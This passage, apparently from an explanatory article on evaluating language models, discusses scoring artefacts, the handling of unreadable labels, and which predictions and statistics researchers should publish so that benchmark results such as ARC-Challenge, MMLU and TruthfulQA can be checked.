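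Some newer results may still contain scoring artefacts. Tran reports that replacing words with easily confused ones changed about fifty answers per model on ARC-Challenge but barely changed accuracy. That test took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer instead of letting the model write one, a method that Hua and colleagues criticise. The October study extracted answers from the models' text on MMLU, the only one of its five reasoning comparisons in which reasoning lowered average accuracy. If reasoning made the answers harder to extract, the scoring could explain part of that decline.

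In a two-label test, the main danger is an answer with no readable label. If the scoring program counts every such answer as "contradiction", for example, the model gets credit for rejecting altered statements that it never clearly rejected, and bad formatting could raise its faithfulness score.

### What to publish

With the following information, other researchers could check most of these problems for themselves.

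| What to publish | What it lets others check |
|---|---|
| The predicted and correct labels for every original and perturbed statement, matched by original | Every score, and whether two models differ by more than chance |
| Accuracy on the originals, on the label-preserving and label-altering items, and on each kind of change | Whether the scores are possible given the accuracies, and where the errors are |
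| Faithfulness and consistency, with the number of pairs behind each | Whether the scoring code used the right pairs |
| The same scores for models that always answer "entailment" or "contradiction" | Whether a good score comes from favouring one label |
| 95% intervals from resampling by original | How much of a difference could be chance |
| How often repeated runs on identical input disagree | How much of the inconsistency comes from wording |
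| The share of unreadable answers, and how the program counts them | Whether formatting affected the scores |

The first row matters most, because others can calculate most of the remaining figures from it. Anyone with the prediction files from the shared task could have found the error in the consistency scores by recalculating them. Faghih and colleagues published their paraphrases, the models' full answers and the grades with their October study.

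The constant-predictor scores are also useful for other measures. Matta and colleagues point out that a model can be perfectly calibrated by reporting its average accuracy as its confidence on every question, even though that confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

An evaluation can test several phrasings without making more model calls than usual. Faghih and colleagues simulated testing two phrasings of half the questions, which takes as many calls as testing one phrasing of every question. On the four benchmarks with at least 600 questions, this reliably estimated three measures to within five percentage points: average accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly in both phrasings, and the share answered correctly in at least one. On TruthfulQA, which has 471 questions, it estimated average accuracy equally reliably, but it did so for the other two measures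 on only about half of the models.
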